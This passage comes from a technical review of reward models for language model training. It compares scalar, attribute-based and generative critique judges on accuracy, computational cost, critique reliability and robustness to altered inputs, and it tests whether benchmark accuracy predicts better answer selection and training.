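| 32, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

ArmoRM averages 69.2 on the same four suites, with one forward pass per answer. That is 1.3 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM with one sampled critique, but 1.8 points lower than the same model with voting over 32 critiques.

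Without filtering, the first eight critiques provide 2.7 of the 3.1 points gained, and the next 24 add 0.4. Voting adds 5.3 points on RMB but 0.9 on PPE Correctness, perhaps because the model's errors there are more consistent.

Filtering adds another 1.8 points with 32 critiques. The meta RM that does the filtering is a scalar model, so the best DeepSeek-GRM result comes from combining critique and scalar models. On PPE Correctness, most of the benefit from filtering comes from instruction following, where accuracy rises from 61.0% to 70.4%, compared with a rise from 69.4% to 70.0% in maths.

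Other models gained less from sampling. Eight samples raised CLoud's average by 0.3 points and that of a pairwise judge by 0.6.

DeepSeek also compared repeated sampling with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27B model scored 88.5 with 32 critiques, and a 671B model scored 88.4 with one. The larger model was trained without reinforcement learning and on less judging data, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of size.

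### Cost per judgment

Wang describes a scalar model's cost as equivalent to generating one token, while o3-mini uses thousands. This is a fair comparison of output, but a scalar model still has to read every token of the prompt and answer. A common rule of thumb counts both reading and writing:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The table uses invented lengths of 100 tokens for the prompt and 400 for each of two answers. A scalar model processes the prompt with each answer, for a total of 1,000 tokens. The critique model is assumed to process 1,200 tokens, including its instructions, and generate 600. The table also assumes that the critique model processes the input again for each critique and that the meta RM processes 1,800 tokens per critique. Compute is shown relative to ArmoRM's, which is set to 1. Scores are averages over the four suites in DeepSeek's comparison.

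| System | Average score | Tokens processed | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 73.3 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 69.2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 1 critique | 67.9 | 1,800 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 8 critiques | 70.6 | 14,400 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 8 critiques, filtered | 72.0 | 28,800 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 critiques | 71.0 | 57,600 | 194 |
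| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 critiques, filtered | 72.8 | 115,200 | 389 |

Under these assumptions, DeepSeek-GRM needs almost 200 times ArmoRM's computation to score 1.8 points higher. Two answers have only two possible orders, so a system that processed each order once and reused the result would process 21,600 tokens for 32 critiques, reducing the computation to about 73 times ArmoRM's. Filtering eight critiques also gives more accuracy for the computation used than generating 32 without a filter.

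Skywork's smallest model does slightly better than the most compute-intensive DeepSeek-GRM setting while using a tiny fraction of the compute. If the doubts about its training data are unfounded, better data improved accuracy far more here than repeated sampling did. Curating the data took substantial work, including about nine months of annotation, but a developer does this only once, whereas a critique model must generate text for every judgment.

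Operation counts also understate the difference in waiting time. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which helps explain the large gaps in Jiao and colleagues' timings. DeepSeek's team considers the inefficiency of generative reward models an obstacle to using them at scale in reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

E-GRM (Xue and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by skipping the reasoning on easy cases. It first generates five quick answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best.

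On the MATH data set, 58% of problems needed no long reasoning. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

| Version | Accuracy | Operations (trillions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons at length | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 |

Xue and colleagues report savings of 62% in time and 49% in operations compared with a system that always reasons. The figures in their table give savings of about 35% and 33%. The 49% figure matches the increase in operations from 15.7 to 23.4, but the saving should be calculated as a decrease from 23.4.

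These measurements appear to concern solving maths problems, so they are only indirect evidence of how much computation judging pairs takes. On RM-Bench, the 32B version of E-GRM scores 79.2, about the same as RM-R1 Instruct 32B, which scores 79.1 and always reasons before its verdict.

Agreement among quick answers is also weaker evidence that they are correct when there are only two options. Five maths solutions rarely reach the same wrong number by chance, but a judge that picks A or B at random five times will give at least four matching verdicts 37.5% of the time. A rule that skips the reasoning when at least four of five quick answers agree would therefore skip it on some pairs where the judge had only guessed.

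## Whether accuracy predicts better selection and training

A more accurate judge is worth the extra resources it uses only if it also picks better answers or trains better language models. Pairwise accuracy predicts both imperfectly because it counts every error equally. As an invented example, suppose four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 9, 3, 2 and 1, and three reward models score them as shown below.

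| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Answer with the highest score | A | A | B | A |
| Training weight on B | −0.24 | −0.24 | +1.13 | +0.85 |

Both models have an accuracy of 83%. Model 1 ranks the two worst answers in the wrong order, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer still gets the best one. Model 2 ranks the two best answers in the wrong order, so the developer gets an answer of quality 3 instead of 9.

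Model 3 also picks the best answer, but its scores would make poor training rewards. The last row shows the weight GRPO, which compares each score with the group's average, would put on answer B. B is worse than the average answer, so training should make it less probable. But Model 3 scores B almost as high as A, so training on its scores would make B more probable.

Selection and training also need scores that are comparable across answers to the same prompt. A pairwise judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three rankings. An error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount affects neither use, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt and GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

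*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy because it counts any departure from the true reward as harmful, when different errors affect training differently. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better language models, using a synthetic setting in which one reward model stood in for human judgment. They tended to, but the correlation was weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

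### Correlations between benchmarks and use

For the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues studied four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series and the language models trained on their scores. The reward models were trained on different preference data, while the language models shared a base model, an algorithm and all settings. RM-Bench accuracy correlated at 0.55 with the language models' results in maths, code and safety (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51). A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and p is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

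In their abstract, Liu and colleagues call the RM-Bench correlation strong, which overstates the evidence. Both p-values are consistent with a sample of 12, presumably four models in three areas, but the three results from each model are not independent. With only four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on hard comparisons for maths and safety but on same-style comparisons for code. They give reasons for this, but choosing measures by area can raise a correlation. They caution that the relationship may not hold for other base models and training methods.

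The evidence that accuracy predicts better selection is much stronger for RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained only on example answers, and had 113 reward models pick the best. A reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks across seven tests, including maths, code and factual questions. Accuracy in the factuality domain was the best single predictor. The 113 models cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the result is weaker evidence about two models only a few points apart.

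In training, by contrast, Malik and colleagues found that a wide range of reward model accuracy made little difference. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. PPO with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the original model to roughly the DPO level. That range of almost 19 points is several times CLoud's gain on RewardBench.

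Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse. Training often failed to improve the language model at all when the reward model came from a different model family. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary for training but not sufficient, and advise developers to train their own base model with a top-ranked reward model's recipe instead of using the finished reward model.

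Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked PPE against human opinion by training language models with selected reward models and letting visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have worse results after training. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit training, which ranks individual answers, while Spearman's rank correlation may suit evaluations that rank whole language models.

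None of these correlations compares critique models with attribute models. For example, the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained are all Bradley-Terry models.

### CLoud's gains in accuracy and selection

The CLoud experiments measured both accuracy and answer selection for the same models. Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared each selected answer with one from a 70B model. The table shows differences, in percentage points, from the classic single-score model of the same size. The last two rows are calculated from the published gaps.

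| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| CLoud, 8B | +4.65 | +1.84 |
| CLoud, 70B | +5.84 | +0.89 |
| 8B, reward head trained on the 405B model's critiques | −0.95 | −1.47 |
| 70B, reward head trained on the 405B model's critiques | +2.81 | −0.67 |

Accuracy and win rate measure different things, so the smaller numbers in the right-hand column do not by themselves mean that most of the benefit disappeared. How the models rank in each column is more informative. The 70B CLoud model gained more accuracy than the 8B model but only half as much win rate. The 70B model in the last row was clearly more accurate than the classic model, but its picks were no better and perhaps slightly worse.

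Even the gain of 1.84 points may be overstated. The 405B model that judged the picks also wrote the critiques used to train CLoud, so CLoud may have learned to favor the responses that model rates highly. Averaging several critiques raised accuracy by up to 0.70 points on reasoning tasks but did not improve selection.

### Good rankings, weak training rewards

*RRC* compares a generative and a single-score reward model in both selection and training. Both models learn from the preferences in HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,000 preference pairs with written human feedback. They start from the same Llama model, in a 3B and an 8B version. The generative model also learns from the written feedback, while the single-score model learns only from which answer people preferred.

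With the 3B base, the generative model was far more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, after a short stage of imitating examples. GRPO needs a number for each answer, so the generative model compared every sampled answer with one reference answer to the same prompt. The reward was the probability it gave to the verdict that the sampled answer was better.

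The table shows results for language models that reason before they answer. AlpacaEval 2 measures a model's win rate against GPT-4's answers to 805 prompts, and WildBench scores answers to 1,024 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | WildBench, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 27.4 | 46.6 |
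| Single-score model | 30.5 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Generative, probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Generative, probability without reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Generative, wins against other samples | 36.4 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| The same, with 8 votes per comparison | 37.8 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 57.8 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
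| The same, with 8 votes per comparison | 37.5 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 59.8 |

With 3B reward models, the generative model's probabilities gave a win rate only 0.9 points higher than the single-score model's, or about seven prompts. With 8B models, the probabilities helped on AlpacaEval 2 but hurt on WildBench. The lead was larger, at 3.1 points, when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead.

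*RRC* explains the weak results by arguing that better answers should get higher rewards and that the gap between two rewards should match the gap in quality. When the reward is the probability of a verdict, the gaps tend not to match, especially after reasoning. Once the model has written that the sampled answer is better, it gives that verdict a probability close to 1, whether the answer is slightly better or much better. If eight answers all get probabilities between 0.98 and 0.99, GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and turns differences that may be noise into full-sized training signals.

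The proposed remedy, ranking-based reward construction, counts wins instead of using the probabilities. In one version, the generative model compares the sampled answers with one another, and each answer earns 0.1 for every other answer it beats. In the other, it compares each answer with a set of "anchor" answers from a fixed language model. The language model is fixed because anchors from the one in training would improve along with it, so an equally good answer would earn less over time. When majority votes among the samples contradict one another, as with A over B, B over C and C over A, the method looks for the ranking that goes against the fewest votes.

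Counting wins raised the AlpacaEval 2 result by 5.0 points with the 3B model and 2.9 with the 8B model, before any voting. This is good evidence that the generative model's rankings contained useful information that its probabilities did not convey.

Win counts still capture gaps in quality only roughly. In the four-answer example, a perfect judge would give the answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. B would then get a training weight of +0.45, although its true weight is −0.24. More samples help, because more answers are then likely to fall between two that differ greatly in quality. The main *RRC* results also don't include a version that turns the single-score model's scores into wins in the same way, so some of the gain may come from replacing scores with ranks, whichever model supplies them.

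The method also takes more computation than a single-score model, which computes eight scores for eight samples. Eight votes on each of the 28 pairs add up to 224 judgments. *RRC* presents anchors as a way to save computation, but with its default of eight anchors, even one vote per comparison takes 64 judgments, more than double the 28 needed to compare each pair of samples once.

### Right verdicts, unreliable critiques

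A critique model can also pick the better answer for a bad reason. Accuracy is a poor measure of how often this happens, as *EnGRICH* shows for two versions of its Gemma 3 12B judge.

| Measure on HelpSteer3 | With a reward for critique quality | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Agreement with human critiques (F1) | 19.4 | 15.0 |

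The two versions differ by one point in accuracy and almost nine points in their rate of unreliable critiques. If both figures cover the same pairs, the better version gives a correct verdict with a reliable critique on about 64% of them, and the other version does so on about 57%. The F1 score, which measures how much the critiques overlap with human ones on pairs that all the compared judges got right, is low for both versions.

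A human critique gives one person's reasons, so a judge that found a different but valid reason would also count as unreliable. GPT-5.5 assessed whether the critiques agreed, which adds its own errors. Even a critique that matches the human one might not reflect why the judge reached its verdict.

Better critiques may still be useful in training. The researchers trained a 4B Qwen3 model for 100 steps with each of several judges. With a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts and valid format, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 84.8 to 83.7. With the full *EnGRICH* judge, it rose to 87.1. On Arena-Hard v2, the model's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with the *EnGRICH* judge. The *EnGRICH* judge was also more accurate, averaging 70.3 over seven benchmarks against 67.4, so its accuracy could also explain the better results.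 Another judge was rewarded for matching human reasons but trained on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The model trained with it scored slightly lower than the one trained with the verdict-only judge on all three tests used to compare the trained models.

### An equivalent check for attribute ratings

An attribute model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, two answers might have equal ratings for helpfulness, coherence and complexity, but the right answer gets 3.0 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, while the wrong one gets 3.2 and 2. With the weights for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the wrong answer scores 0.15 higher for correctness and 0.33 lower for verbosity. The right answer wins by 0.18 because the model rated it as less verbose, even though it also rated it as less correct.

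The closest equivalent to the *EnGRICH* check would be to count how often, among the pairs an attribute model ranks correctly, its rating for the relevant attribute favours the wrong answer. The relevant attribute is correctness for a pair that differs in one fact, and safety for a harmful request.

Comparing a model's ratings with human ratings is useful but not enough. Human ratings for helpfulness and correctness are almost interchangeable in HelpSteer2, so a model that gave its estimate of general quality as both ratings would agree well with people on each. A stricter test changes one attribute at a time and checks that only that attribute's rating changes. The plot of Nemotron's correctness and verbosity ratings on RM-Bench is a partial version of this test, and the model did poorly in maths and code.

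People also need to check the weights, which is easy because the weights and ratings fully determine the score. Ratings are harder to check. A low correctness rating doesn't identify the error, so a person has to go through the answer to verify it. A critique that identifies the error is easier to verify.

### Altered prompts and answers

Small changes to the input can also show what a score depends on. *Reward Auditor* tests 26 reward models on RM-Bench pairs before and after ten kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding a random username, a meaningless web link or typing errors. The other five alter the answers, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding Markdown or translating them.

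The test measures confidence, the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so a positive number means the change lowered confidence on average. The table gives effect sizes for chat. Its last column shows how many of the ten changes caused a statistically significant drop.

| Model | Kind | Username | Web link | Typing errors | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation | Significant drops |
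|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8B | Single-score | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 5 |
| ArmoRM, built on it | Attribute | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Single-score | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, built on it | Attribute | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Generative | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.22 | 0.23 | 2 |
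| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Generative | 0.02 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5 |

Both attribute models are much less sensitive to clutter in the prompt than the single-score models they were built from, but about as sensitive to translation. The lower sensitivity to clutter is an advantage that their average accuracy does not show, though differences in training data could also explain it. The generative judges' confidence falls less when the answers are in another language, but adding Markdown lowers the confidence of two of the three.

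The generative judges are general chat models, so their results are weak evidence about models trained to write critiques. Qwen3-8B's count of five significant drops may also be too high, because four of them are smaller than a drop of 0.174 that the paper treats as insignificant for UltraRM-13B. This should not happen with samples of equal size.

A reward model can be robust without being accurate, since one that always guessed would lose no confidence under any change. Tulu-2-DPO-13B has no significant drops in chat, but Liu and colleagues measured its overall RM-Bench accuracy at only 63.8%.

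*Reward Auditor* also connects robustness to training. The researchers picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two. The riskier the reward model, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. If every low-risk reward model did better than every high-risk one and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The comparison also measures only how much the altered data hurt, so a reward model that trained two equally poor language models would score well.
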